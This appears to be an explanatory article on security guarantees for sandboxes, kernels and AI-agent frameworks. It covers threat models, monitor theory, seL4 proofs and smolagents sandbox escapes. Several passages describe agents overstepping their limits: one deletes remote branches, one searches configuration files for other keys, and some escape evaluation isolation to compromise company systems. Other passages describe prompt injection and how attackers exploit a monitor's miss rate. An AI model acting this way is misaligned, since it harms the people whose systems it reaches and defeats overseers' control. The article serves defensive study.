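# Security guarantees and their limits in frameworks that run untrusted code or AI agents

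## What a security guarantee is and who relies on it

Much of the code a computer runs comes from strangers. A web browser runs scripts from every page it opens, a cloud company runs its customers' programs side by side, and a programmer who starts a project usually installs dozens of packages by people they have never met. AI agents add to this by writing code and commands that run before any human has read them, on machines that hold real files and passwords. The software that runs such code, called a framework, normally includes protections, but these differ a good deal in what they guarantee. A few work against any attacker, as long as certain assumptions about the machine are true. Many others stop a fair share of harmful actions, with no guarantee of stopping any particular one.

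*Untrusted code* is code that someone runs without assuming that the person or model that wrote it is competent or well-meaning. Even a careful colleague's script is untrusted if the person running it doesn't rely on the colleague's care. An *agent* is an AI model connected to tools that turn its output into actions, such as running a command or sending a request.

### A coding agent on a laptop

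Suppose a developer asks a coding agent on their laptop to fix a failing test. The agent reads the repository (the folder with the project's source code and history), installs the packages the project depends on, runs the tests, edits some files and runs the tests again. The laptop also holds the developer's email, the keys to the company's servers and the source code of three other projects. These have nothing to do with the failing test, but a program the developer starts can ordinarily read nearly all of them.

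The *framework author* writes and publishes the software that connects the model to the laptop's command line. They choose the default settings and can fix a flaw in the next version, but they cannot see this particular laptop and do not know which keys are stored on it. The *deployer* installs and configures the framework and connects it to real data and systems; in a company this may be the IT department. The deployer can find out what is at stake and decides which folders and network addresses the agent can reach, but mostly trusts the framework's inner workings without checking them. The *user* types the task, answers any questions that come up, and is the only one who knows what they meant by the task. On a private laptop the same person is both deployer and user, which makes it easy to forget that the roles are separate.

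*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes a program that vets the actions of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic supplies the program's fixed instructions and leaves three settings to be chosen locally: which environments to trust, what to block and what to exempt. Anything the agent decides on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

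### The threat model and what it leaves over

A *threat model* states what someone wants to protect, from which attackers, and what they trust. On the laptop, the deployer might want to protect every file outside the project folder, especially the keys. The attackers are anyone who wrote one of the packages or any text that the agent reads, and the model itself. The deployer trusts the operating system, their own configuration and the *sandbox*, an environment that restricts what the code inside it can read, change or contact. This threat model doesn't cover theft of the laptop. That requires a different defense, such as disk encryption, which doesn't protect against a malicious package.

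Network traffic that leaves a sandbox is *egress*. Deployers usually limit it with an *allowlist*, a list of permitted items, and block everything else. For the test-fixing agent, the list might include the public package registry and the company's code server.

The *trusted computing base* is the set of components that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. "Trusted" means that the guarantee depends on these components, whether or not anyone has checked them. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* explains the word as "We trust that it works right." For an agent, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several American universities, includes the host operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy and the *reference monitor*, which permits or rejects each action according to the policy.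 The paper excludes the model, so the monitor must be ready for any request from it, including one that could break the monitor, just as an operating system must be ready for anything a hostile program sends.

On the laptop, the deployer's configuration file is part of the trusted computing base, so an agent that can edit its own permission settings can remove its restrictions without exploiting a software flaw. The monitor protects only the routes that pass through it. If it checks every file access but misses one kind of network request, the deployer has no guarantee about what leaves the machine.

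Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) observe in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that in many AI systems the model has ended up inside the trusted computing base. This happens whenever the model's own judgement is the only protection for the developer's keys against a bad instruction. Other frameworks deliberately include more in the base. Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, openly trusts the code it runs.

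*Residual risk* is the risk that remains with safeguards in place. An agent that can write only in the project folder can still destroy the files there or send the project's source code to an address on the allowlist. The operating system may have an undiscovered flaw. The sandbox may also fail to start because the laptop lacks a feature the sandbox needs. If the framework then continues without protection, it *fails open*; if it stops, it *fails closed*. A deployer can't tell how large the residual risk is without knowing which of these their framework does.

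### If A, then P

A *guarantee* says that if assumptions A hold, then property P holds against every attacker in a set T. On the laptop, for example, suppose the operating system and the sandbox work as designed, and the configuration lists only the project folder as writable (A). Then code inside the sandbox cannot change any file outside that folder (P), no matter who wrote the code or what goal the model was pursuing (T).

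The claim covers every attacker in T, however skilled or patient. This form also helps investigators after a breach, because if an attacker in T has broken P, they know that at least one assumption in A was false and can look for it.

A claim can have this form and still be of little use. The claim above restricts only writes, so the agent could read every key on the laptop without violating it. If A included "all packages come from honest people", the deployer would be assuming that most of the problem doesn't exist. Even perfect enforcement of a policy doesn't show that the policy was the right one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats it as an open research problem to verify that a policy captures what the user and the system's owners intended.

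A *best-effort safeguard* stops some harmful actions but guarantees no property against a determined attacker. Examples include approval prompts and classifiers, which are models that judge each action before it runs. The natural measure of such a safeguard is its *miss rate*, or false-negative rate, which is the share of harmful actions it lets through. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a monitor correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time, attackers can exploit the remaining 1%. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would have a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). The real odds are worse for the defender, because attackers can search systematically for inputs that look harmless to a model and reuse any they find.

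The same monitor works much better against accidents. An agent that mistakes one folder for another isn't trying to evade the monitor, so a 1% miss rate means that about one accident in a hundred gets through. Deployers can therefore learn little from a miss rate until they know what kind of harm the testers measured it on.

### What Microsoft undertakes to repair

Product descriptions seldom use the if-then form, so deployers often have to guess which kind of protection they have. A practical test is what the maintainer does when someone reports a way around the protection. Microsoft has stated its policy for Windows publicly since September 2018, when it published its security servicing criteria. Nate Warfield of the company's Security Response Center said the purpose was to be more open with researchers and customers about which flaws it would fix.

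Microsoft intends to fix a reported flaw if it violates the goal or intent of a security boundary or security feature and is severe enough to meet the bar for servicing, meaning an update or guidance for versions already in use. If the flaw fails either test, Microsoft by default considers it for a future version, though it may make exceptions.

A *security boundary* is a separation between parts of a system that are trusted differently, which the maintainer commits to defending and repairing. Microsoft names ten in Windows, and no other component counts as one. They include the separations between users, between virtual machines, and between ordinary programs and the kernel, the core of the operating system.

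| Class | Example | Stated goal | If someone reports a serious bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security boundary | Virtual machine boundary | One guest machine cannot, without authorisation, access or tamper with another's code and data | Microsoft intends to fix it |
| Security feature | Windows Defender Application Control | Only code that conforms to the device's policy can run | Microsoft intends to fix it |
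| Defence-in-depth feature | AppLocker | Prevent unauthorised applications from executing | No fix by default |

The goals of the last two are worded almost identically, so a deployer could not tell from the goals alone which one Microsoft guarantees. Defence-in-depth features add protection but may have limitations by design. Microsoft reasons that bypassing one poses no direct risk by itself, because the attacker also needs a flaw in a security boundary or some other technique, such as deceiving the user.

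A mechanism can also work reliably without being classed as a security guarantee. Processors can consistently refuse to run code from memory marked as data, and Christodorescu and colleagues use this as their model of a dependable mechanism. Yet Microsoft classifies Data Execution Prevention, the corresponding Windows feature, as defence in depth. A mechanism can work exactly as designed and still leave an attacker other ways to misuse a faulty program.

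Microsoft counts administrators and their processes as part of the Windows trusted computing base. If a developer runs a coding agent with administrator rights on a Windows laptop, Microsoft therefore does not guarantee that Windows will keep the agent out of the kernel. Microsoft also states explicitly that Windows Server Containers, which share a kernel with the host, are not a security boundary between hostile tenants. It recommends Hyper-V containers for that purpose because they do provide such a boundary.

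User Account Control, the Windows dialog that asks for consent before a program gets administrator rights, illustrates what the "security boundary" label changes. In 2007, Microsoft's *PsExec, User Account Control and Security Boundaries* described a boundary as "a wall through which code and data can't pass" without a policy's authorisation. User Account Control did not qualify because, for convenience, it let a person's ordinary and elevated programs share one account. Bypasses therefore did not count as security bugs, however easy they were. By January 2026, a public collection cited by Google Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, listed 81 of them. Some silent bypasses still worked on the newest Windows 11, and malware regularly used known ones.

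Microsoft then built a replacement, Administrator Protection, which runs elevated programs under a separate hidden account. Microsoft declared it a new boundary and promised to fix any reported security bugs. Project Zero's researcher found nine ways to bypass it in preview versions, and Microsoft fixed them all. Another turned up in June 2026. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42829* (2026), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, records its public identifier, its severity score of 7.8 out of 10 and the affected Windows builds. Microsoft had disabled the feature in December 2025 over an application compatibility problem, and in spring 2026 its documentation still gave only "a later date" for the feature's return.

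### The objection that attackers ignore the label

Attackers can ignore Microsoft's lists. In *Forget vulnerable drivers* (2023), Gabriel Landau of the security company Elastic describes reporting two flaws that together let someone with administrator rights reach the kernel. Microsoft declined to act because the attack required those rights, and eleven months later both flaws were still open. Landau found this hard to reconcile with Microsoft's practice of blocking known faulty drivers to keep administrators from tampering with the kernel, since the flaws he reported allow the same tampering.

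In *Lazarus and the FudModule Rootkit* (2024), Jan Vojtěšek documents a real case of this harm, in which a hacking group crossed the same boundary through a previously unknown flaw to disable security software. Microsoft did patch that flaw, although Vojtěšek thinks it may only barely have met the criteria.

In June 2024 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that Microsoft's response centre had routinely turned down vulnerability reports because they crossed no "security boundary", a term that former employees said had no formal definition at the time. One of these reports came from Andrew Harris, a Microsoft engineer who had found that an intruder in control of a customer's own login server could pass as any of that customer's users in the cloud. The centre answered that the boundary was at the server, which the intruder would first have to break into. Russian state hackers later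 used the weakness in the SolarWinds campaign against American government agencies. The assumption that customers' servers would stay intact had failed. Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings, and replied that it sets priorities by customer disruption, exploitability and available mitigations.

The main argument for the label is that it records a commitment, and that a stronger word would not make a weak separation any stronger. Vojtěšek accepts this, since attackers still get from administrator to kernel and calling that line a boundary would give users a false sense of security. Landau himself expects "a difficult and ongoing arms race" there, with no final fix. Microsoft's old defence of its leaky sandboxes, that they are better than none, is fair as long as nobody relies on them.

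This resolves the complaint about the word but not the one about repairs. A flaw can do enormous damage without crossing any named boundary, and a maintainer who stops at the first question will leave it unfixed. Shostack + Friends Blog objects to the idea that a boundary exists only once a company commits to defending it. It argues that companies should commit to the boundaries they define and publicly abandon those that prove no good. The Harris case supports doing this publicly, because without a published definition the maintainer could decide after each report what it had promised. A published list at least shows deployers where to expect no help and therefore where they need other protection.

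### Four reasons an agent may do harm

An agent may take a harmful action without an attacker being involved. Anthropic distinguishes four causes of harmful actions. In *overeagerness*, the agent understands the task but takes steps the user would not have approved. One user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a project's code, and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only local ones. Another agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other keys. In an *honest mistake*, the agent has its facts wrong, for instance when it mistakes a shared resource for a test copy. In *prompt injection*, instructions hidden in content the agent reads divert it from the user's task to an attacker's. A text file inside one of the laptop's packages could carry such instructions. In *misalignment*,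 the agent pursues a goal of its own.

In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that it did not see misalignment in practice. That is one company's report on its own models, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident that is in tension with it. Agents in internal evaluations, running with reduced safeguards, used shared infrastructure to get past their isolation and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper presents this as agents themselves exploiting the systems meant to confine them. It is debatable whether this was misalignment or overeagerness on a large scale, but a threat model that lists only outsiders would have missed it either way.

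Ordinary untrusted code raises fewer of these problems than AI agents do. A package can contain malicious code or honest mistakes from its author, but it doesn't interpret the user's task, so it can't overstep that task by trying too hard to complete it. It also has no goals beyond those somebody programmed. Ordinary software does have a problem similar to prompt injection. Databases long executed some input as commands, and programmers dealt with this by sending commands and data separately. A language model receives both as a single stream of text, and persistent attackers have so far got round every attempt to mark which is which.

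A guarantee whose T is "any code and any model" covers all four causes, since a monitor can block a prohibited action whatever prompted it. But the agent that tried to delete the branches was using access it had, so only a policy fitted to the task would have stopped it. Such policies are much easier to write for ordinary programs. An Android app has a fixed set of tasks, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and the user can review them at installation. Christodorescu and colleagues show how this approach fails for an agent in a web browser. A user tells it to comment on issue 745 in a project tracker. The right policy lets the agent open that page and write in the comment box, and nothing more. Then the user asks for a summary of the same issue. The agent no longer needs to write anything, so the policy should shrink. But the agent has already read the page, so the context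 used to work out its new permissions may include text written by a stranger.

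## What can be enforced on untrusted code in principle

A deployer who has found the right policy still needs a mechanism to enforce it, and whole classes of mechanism cannot enforce certain policies. The most obvious mechanism is a checker that reads each package or script before it runs and rejects the harmful ones. No such checker can be right about every program, and because this limit is mathematical, better tools can't remove it.

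### Why no checker can recognise every harmful program

No checker can always finish and correctly answer, for every program, whether that program would ever delete the user's files. Suppose such a checker existed. Someone could take any calculation, such as a search for a number with some unusual property, and write a short program that runs it and then deletes the user's files. This program deletes the files if and only if the calculation ends, so the checker's answer would also settle whether the calculation ends. But Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can settle that question for all calculations.

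Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this to nearly every question about behaviour. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no program can correctly sort all programs into the two groups. The theorem doesn't apply to questions about a program's text. A checker can tell whether the text contains a particular delete command, but that doesn't show what the program will do. Behavioural questions are technically decidable for real computers, because their memory is finite, but in practice there are too many states to check. One kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states.

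A checker that always gives an answer must therefore sometimes be wrong. Virus scanners accept some harmful programs. A checker meant to support a guarantee must instead reject every program it can't show to be harmless, including many harmless ones.

Such rejections are less of a problem if programmers supply the missing argument themselves. In *proof-carrying code*, a program comes with a mathematical proof that it obeys the recipient's policy, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) describes this as a way to do without monitoring. The recipient doesn't have to trust the programmer, because checking a proof is easy even when finding it was hard.

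AI has recently made such proofs much easier to write. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs concern crashes, memory errors and failed assertions, for inputs under 64 megabytes in a modelled computing environment. A library that secretly sent keys to its author could still pass, because it could do so without any of these faults.

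In *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), AI agents at Google DeepMind proved stronger properties, secrecy and authentication, for the machine code of the reference implementation of Signal, a protocol for encrypted messaging. The 6.5 million lines of proof establish these properties only if the specifications and processor model, about 26,000 lines in total, are correct.

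Most packages on the developer's laptop come without any proof of how they will behave. If the sandbox blocks a program's access to the user's files, the program can't delete them, and nobody has to answer the undecidable question of whether it would. Frameworks therefore have to restrict code as well as inspect it.

### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor only has to recognise whether a program's next step would delete a protected file, which is easier than a checker's task of predicting whether the program will ever delete one. Schneider asked which policies a mechanism can enforce if it can only observe the steps of one execution and stop the program before a forbidden step. Firewalls, reference monitors and most operating system protections work this way.

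Schneider treats an execution as a finite or infinite sequence of steps, and a program as the set of all executions it could produce. The monitor observes only one execution, up to its current step, so it can't compare that execution with others the program might have produced. It also can't allow a bad step because a later one might make up for it, since the program may stop before then.

Policies that fit these limits are *safety properties*. Let Γ be the set of permitted executions. Γ is a safety property if, for every execution σ,

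σ ∉ Γ ⇒ ∃i ∀τ: σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ

Here σ[..i] is the first i steps of σ, and τ is any continuation. In words, every forbidden execution violates the policy within some finite *prefix* (its first i steps, for some i), and nothing the program does afterwards can undo the violation. Schneider proved that monitors of this kind cannot enforce any policy that isn't a safety property.

Access control is a safety property, because an unauthorised read is a violation the moment it happens. The rule "the agent must eventually restore every setting it changes" is not a safety property, because the agent could still restore the settings after any finite wait. A deployer can make it one by adding a limit, such as "within 50 steps", but a monitor that stops the agent at step 50 still leaves the settings changed.

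Schneider writes enforceable policies as *security automata*. The automaton has a few states, and arrows show which steps the program may take from each. If no arrow fits the next step, the monitor stops the program. Here is an automaton for "no network send after reading a secret", adapted from Schneider's own example:

```
                    read a secret
start --> [ CLEAN ] --------------> [ HOLDS SECRET ]
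           |     ^                    |          ^
           +-----+                    +----------+
        any step except            any step except
        reading a secret           a network send
```

On the laptop, the agent begins in the CLEAN state and can download packages freely. When it opens the file with the server keys, the automaton moves to HOLDS SECRET. The agent can still edit code and run the tests, but if it then tries to contact the package registry, the automaton has no arrow for that action, so the monitor stops the agent before the message leaves.

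As with any reference monitor, the program must be unable to tamper with the automaton or send by a route the automaton doesn't check. Schneider warns that some ways of sending may be buried deep in the system. The monitor must also be able to stop whatever it monitors, which isn't always possible. For example, "nobody waits more than ten seconds for the printer" is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it because it can't stop time.

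A framework author can build a complicated policy by combining simple monitors of this kind. For example, a monitor that enforces a rule about files and another that enforces a rule about the network will together enforce both rules. Monitors with more power than Schneider allowed can enforce somewhat more policies. One that can delay steps can enforce "either all of these file changes take effect or none does" by holding the changes until the last one is ready.

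### Why secrecy is not a property of single executions

Often the deployer wants something less blunt than a ban on sending. They want the agent's output to reveal nothing about the keys, and would be happy for it to send anything else. Consider three tiny programs that each read one secret bit and print one bit:

| Program | When the secret is 0 | When the secret is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always prints 0 | prints 0 | prints 0 |
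| Always prints 1 | prints 1 | prints 1 |
| Copies the secret | prints 0 | prints 1 |

Only the copying program leaks the secret. But any rule that checks executions one at a time and permits the two harmless programs must also permit the copying program. The rule has to accept "secret 0, prints 0" and "secret 1, prints 0" to permit the program that always prints 0, and "secret 0, prints 1" and "secret 1, prints 1" to permit the program that always prints 1. These four are the only possible executions, so they include both executions of the copying program. Detecting the leak requires comparing those two executions to see that the output changes with the secret.

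In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave the standard definition of this kind of secrecy, which they called *noninterference*. It divides users into "high" ones, who may see secrets, and "low" ones, who may not. A system satisfies it if removing everything the high users do changes nothing that the low users observe. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, restate it for a deterministic system with a set T of possible executions:

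∀t ∈ T ∃t′ ∈ T: t′ has no high inputs, and t′ has the same low events as t

Suppose the secret bit is a high input, the printed bit is a low event, and each program treats a missing secret as 0. The copying program then fails the definition because it can print 1 with the secret but never without it. The two constant programs pass.

Clarkson and Schneider call policies of this more general kind *hyperproperties*. A property P is a set of executions, and a system whose set of executions is T satisfies it if every execution in T belongs to P (T ⊆ P). A hyperproperty H is a set of such sets, and the system satisfies it if T is one of them (T ∈ H). Some policies unrelated to secrecy also need this form, such as "the average response time over all executions is under one second", because no single slow response violates it.

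This distinction matters for anyone who builds monitors. Removing executions can never break a safety property, so stopping a program is always an acceptable response, but for secrecy it may not be. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that can output 0, 1 or the secret bit, with the choice left unspecified. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies a policy that requires only this. Removing the options to output a fixed 0 or 1 leaves a subset of the original behaviour that always reveals the secret. The intervention itself can also reveal information. If a monitor stops a program only when the secret is 1, anyone who notices the stop learns the bit.

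### Enforcing secrecy with a stricter rule

A monitor can still protect a secret by enforcing a safety property stricter than secrecy. The automaton above does this by blocking all network sends after the agent reads a key. Anything the agent sent earlier can't depend on the key. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent information flow all enforce a policy that implies the absence of a flow but isn't equivalent to it.

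Protecting secrets this way means that the monitor also blocks harmless runs. At the extreme, a rule that permits no executions protects every secret but is useless. Suppose the test-fixing agent opens a configuration file that happens to contain a password and then requests one more public package. The request would reveal nothing about the password, but the monitor blocks it. Ruling out a leak would require knowing what the agent would have sent had the password been different, and the monitor can observe only what the agent did.

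How many harmless runs a strict rule blocks depends on where the deployer draws it. If the sandbox contains no keys, the agent never enters the HOLDS SECRET state and can use the network throughout. This works for fixing a test, but not for a task that needs the keys. Some agent designs refuse fewer runs because they track where each piece of data came from, but they must still refuse some harmless ones.

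### Lampson's confinement problem

All of this assumes that the designer knows the routes by which information can leave. Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) examines those routes through the case of a customer who gives private data to someone else's program and wants to be certain that the program passes nothing back to its owner. On the laptop, the developer is the customer and whoever wrote an installed package is the owner. Lampson points out that a leak usually leaves no sign, whereas a program that does its job badly gives the customer wrong results as evidence.

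Lampson lists several ways out, which fall into three categories. *Storage channels* are places that the confined program can write and an outsider can read, such as a temporary file. They include less obvious ones, like the lock that stops two programs from opening a file at once, since an outsider can test whether the file is locked. *Legitimate channels* exist for a good reason but can carry extra information. Lampson's example is the bill for the service, which the owner must see. *Covert channels* were never intended for communication. By working the computer harder or less hard, a program can affect how fast other programs run, and one of those can measure the difference. (Later writers use "covert channel" more broadly, for hidden storage channels as well.)

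Total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program, would close these channels. Lampson calls this rule impractical because even an ordinary request to the operating system can carry a signal. The alternative is *masking*, in which the customer decides in advance everything the program sends through a channel. Charging a fixed price, for example, masks any signal in the bill. To mask processor load, the system might have to slow the program down or generate unneeded disk activity, so that an outsider sees the same pattern whatever the program does.

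Security guarantees usually leave out covert channels for two reasons. First, nobody can be sure of having found them all, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method would do so in a system of even moderate complexity. Second, masking a channel deliberately wastes capacity. Lampson suggests a less wasteful alternative, which is to limit how much information a channel can carry per second. Noise slows the sender but doesn't close the channel, because the sender can repeat and encode a message until it gets through.

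Whether a limit on the leak rate is good enough depends on the size of the secret. At one bit per second, a program would need about 250 years to leak a one-gigabyte customer database but under five minutes to leak a 256-bit encryption key. Slowing the channel therefore protects well against bulk theft but hardly at all against the loss of a key, which is the greater worry on the developer's laptop.

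Modern processors have made covert channels harder to close. They keep recently used data in caches that programs share, so one program's activity changes how quickly the next one runs. Rob Sison (2026) explains in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that, to close these channels, an operating system must either give each program its own part of the shared hardware or, before switching programs, clear all traces of the last one and wait until a fixed time. When researchers in Sison's group tested x86 and Arm processors, they found no instructions for clearing some of this state, so an operating system could not close some channels. An experimental processor now has the missing instructions.

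### The seL4 kernel as the strongest practical case

seL4 is an operating system kernel that isolates the programs running on top of it. It is a *microkernel*, which means that it does very little itself and leaves drivers, file storage and networking to ordinary programs. Gernot Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts its size at 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code. Mainstream operating systems, on which containers and most virtual machines depend, have tens of millions.

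Because seL4 is so small, its developers could prove things about it that nobody has proved for a mainstream system. The seL4 project distinguishes several results:

- *Functional correctness*: the kernel's source code, written in C, behaves exactly as its specification describes.
- *Binary correctness*: the machine code does the same, so nobody has to trust the compiler.
- *Integrity*: a program can't change data without authorisation.
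- *Availability*: a program can't interfere with another's access to resources.
- *Confidentiality*: a program can't learn another's information without authorisation.

The last three are proofs about the specification, and functional correctness extends them to the code. They also hold for every program that runs on the kernel, whoever wrote it, so T in the guarantee is as wide as it can be.

The proofs cover particular configurations of the kernel. The table combines seL4's *Verified Configurations* with newer results from Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the verification work. A dash means that neither source lists the property.

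| Configuration | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (Sabre Lite board) | yes | yes | yes |
| 32-bit Arm, with support for virtual machines | yes | – | – |
| 64-bit Arm | yes | yes, since April 2025 | yes, since August 2026 |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V, real-time version | yes, since June 2026 | – | – |
| 64-bit x86 | yes, except for one optimised code path | – | – |

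Heiser adds that the proofs apply only when the kernel runs on a single processor core. A developer's laptop has several cores and often an x86 processor, for which the table shows no security proof. So even the best-verified kernel would not give the developer a proved guarantee on that laptop.

Much of the gap is due to the labour of writing proofs. The first functional correctness proof, finished in 2009, took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C, and Heiser estimates that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size. AI-written proofs, such as those for Signal, may well reduce that labour.

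The theorems also require the deployer to configure the system correctly. Integrity fails if the configuration gives two supposedly isolated programs write access to each other. Confidentiality holds only between *domains*, groups of programs that take turns on the processor according to a fixed schedule. This schedule is masking in Lampson's sense, since a program can't signal to another domain by using more or less of its time. Until 2026, the developer had to choose one schedule for the whole life of the system, whatever the programs turned out to need. Since version 15.0.0, a system can switch between several fixed schedules, for instance one for starting up and one for normal operation.

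### What the seL4 proofs assume

In seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the developers list what has to be true for the theorems to apply:

- About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (on Arm) are correct, including the code that manages the processor's caches.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code have brought the kernel into a correct initial state.
- The hardware works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
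- Devices that can write directly to memory, such as some network cards, are absent or don't misbehave.
- For confidentiality only, the model of the hardware includes every channel through which information can flow.

The developers write of the last assumption, "We know this not to be the case." The proof covers all storage channels inside the kernel but no timing channels, so two domains could still communicate through a shared cache without contradicting the theorem. Sison's group is working on a proof that also covers timing channels, for processors that have the necessary instructions.

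The kernel's record so far is consistent with the proofs being sound and the assumptions being the weak point. The project says that since 2009 nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code, while every class of unverified code has had some. The seL4 project's (2026) notes for version 16.0.0, published in July 2026, describe two flaws that reached verified configurations. One let a program with certain permissions crash the whole system, because the kernel skipped a check before a cache operation. The other could let one program's value in a processor register overwrite another's. The proofs had wrongly assumed that both cache handling and the switch between programs were correct. Later in 2026 the project released version 17.0.0 after an audit of the code that the proofs don't cover, and thanked Anthropic for reporting a number of the problems.

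The published list made that audit possible. Someone attacking or defending seL4 can concentrate on a few thousand lines of code and a few hardware questions, whereas in an ordinary kernel the fault could be anywhere.

Sison identifies one more gap, between the specification and what programmers believe about it. seL4 programmers read a reference manual that describes in English what each request to the kernel does, but nobody has yet proved that the formal specification matches the manual. The hardest cases are requests that wait for another program to act, since any number of unrelated events can happen in the meantime. Sison's group has nearly completed the proofs for a few of these requests and plans to extend them to others.

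## Isolating code by interpreter, operating system and virtual machine

Few deployers can run their agents on seL4, so most choose among the kinds of isolation that ordinary computers offer, which differ in where a forbidden action fails. Suppose a package on the developer's laptop contains code that tries to read the server keys. The language's interpreter can reject the instruction, the operating system's kernel can reject the request to open the file, or the code can run in a virtual machine that doesn't contain the file. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) sorts today's sandboxes for coding agents into these three groups.

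Isolation generally gets stronger from the interpreter to the virtual machine, but the order isn't strict. Prasakis considers containers, which share the host's kernel, weaker than virtual machines. Seatbelt, the sandbox built into macOS, is harder to compare with a virtual machine, and Prasakis doesn't say which is stronger because that depends on the threat model.

### Sandboxes inside a programming language

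An interpreter runs a program by reading its instructions and carrying them out. A framework author who controls the interpreter can leave out dangerous functions, such as the one that opens files. This needs few resources and no administrator rights, and it works on any operating system. But the program still runs inside an ordinary process with all the user's rights, so the trusted computing base includes the interpreter, its libraries and every object the program can reach. If the program can reach an omitted function by any route, nothing else stops it from reading the keys.

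Python once had a restricted mode, the `rexec` module, which ran code with a reduced set of built-in functions. In 2001, Python 2.2 introduced a new kind of class that gave programs more ways to inspect the objects around them. The developers disabled `rexec` in version 2.3 because it had known security holes that they could not readily fix, and Python 3 dropped it. Victor Stinner, a Python core developer, later spent three years on a project called pysandbox. In 2013 he declared it broken by design and advised people to put the whole Python process inside an external sandbox.

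The Node.js `vm` module runs JavaScript with its own set of global variables. This keeps two programs from overwriting each other's names, but the documentation warns that the module "is not a security mechanism". The vm2 package was meant to make it one by wrapping every object that passed between the host program and the untrusted code in a layer of checks, but researchers kept finding objects that the layer missed. In July 2023, after several critical escapes in under a year, the maintainer ended the project and pointed users to a package that keeps the two sides in separate memory. Work on vm2 later resumed, and another critical escape became public in January 2026.

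Java's Security Manager was the most ambitious of these sandboxes. It dates from the 1990s, when browsers downloaded and ran small Java programs called applets. Before any sensitive operation, Java's library called the Security Manager, which checked the permissions of all the code in the chain of calls leading to that operation. This prevented untrusted code from gaining the rights of trusted code by calling it. More than a thousand library methods had to include this check, and a single omission could create a vulnerability. Browsers eventually dropped applets, and few server programs used the Security Manager, so Java's developers were maintaining these checks for very few people. They marked it for removal in Java 17 (2021) and permanently disabled it in Java 24 (2025). For untrusted code, they recommend containers and other protections outside Java.

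These projects failed for much the same reason. In languages such as Python and JavaScript, objects hold references to other objects, so untrusted code can start from a harmless value, follow references to its class and then to related classes, and eventually reach a part of the interpreter that can open files. Whoever writes the sandbox has to block every such path, while the language's developers add new ones with each version. To keep promising that the sandbox works, the developers would have to check every new feature against it, even though hardly anyone uses it. They usually drop the promise, since the operating system offers better isolation.

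Some languages can still confine code. WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs, was designed from the start to run untrusted code in browsers. A WebAssembly program starts with access only to a block of memory and can call only the functions that its host provides, so there is no existing access to remove. Hardened JavaScript comes closer to this design by freezing the language's built-in objects and giving each piece of code only the references it needs. Both still depend on the runtime that translates the code for the processor, and a bug there can break the separation. Browser makers therefore add protection outside the language. Chromium, the open-source base of Google's browser, puts websites in separate processes and restricts those processes with an operating-system sandbox.

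### smolagents and its incomplete lists

Hugging Face's smolagents is a library for building agents that write their actions as short Python programs. By default, these programs run on the user's machine in a component called LocalPythonExecutor. The Hugging Face tutorial *Secure code execution* explains how this executor works.

The executor converts the program into a *syntax tree*, which represents it as nested operations, and carries out those operations one at a time instead of passing the program to the ordinary Python interpreter. For example, the line `import os` would give the program access to the operating system's functions, but by default the executor stops with an error because `os` isn't on its list of authorised modules. The default list has eleven modules for such things as mathematics, dates and random numbers, and the user can add others. The executor also rejects any type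 of operation it hasn't been programmed to handle, and it interrupts a loop after a million iterations.

When the program calls an authorised function, however, ordinary Python runs that function, and the executor doesn't check the steps inside it. Each entry on the list therefore also allows any code that it calls. Hugging Face warns that some modules that look harmless contain references to dangerous ones, and that even the module for random numbers can give access to `os`. The executor has an extra check for this case. No check can stop an agent from using an authorised image library to save thousands of images until the disk is full, because the program uses only what the user allowed. The security consultancy NCC Group advises against adding modules and recommends that developers instead write a specific, limited tool for anything that needs the internet or a database.

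Two vulnerabilities from 2025 came from gaps in the lists. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail* describes a flaw in smolagents 1.14.0. The developers had assumed that the modules and functions they allowed were harmless, but attackers could use some of them to run any code. Hugging Face fixed this in version 1.17.0. CVE-2025-9959 affected every version before 1.21.0, including the one with that fix. JFrog's *Smolagents Local Python Sandbox Escape* (2025) attributes it to incomplete checks on special attributes, through which Python objects expose their inner workings. The developers had assumed that these checks recognised every dangerous use of the attributes. The same problem had ended Python's restricted mode two decades earlier.

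An untampered model can write code that specifically attacks the executor after reading a malicious web page, and JFrog's advisory names prompt injection as the attack route. The tutorial lists this danger elsewhere, but it plays down the risk of such attacks by arguing that they require a tampered model, which is unlikely to come from a trusted provider. Hugging Face's report that it has used the executor for many purposes without seeing any damage is evidence about accidents rather than deliberate attacks.

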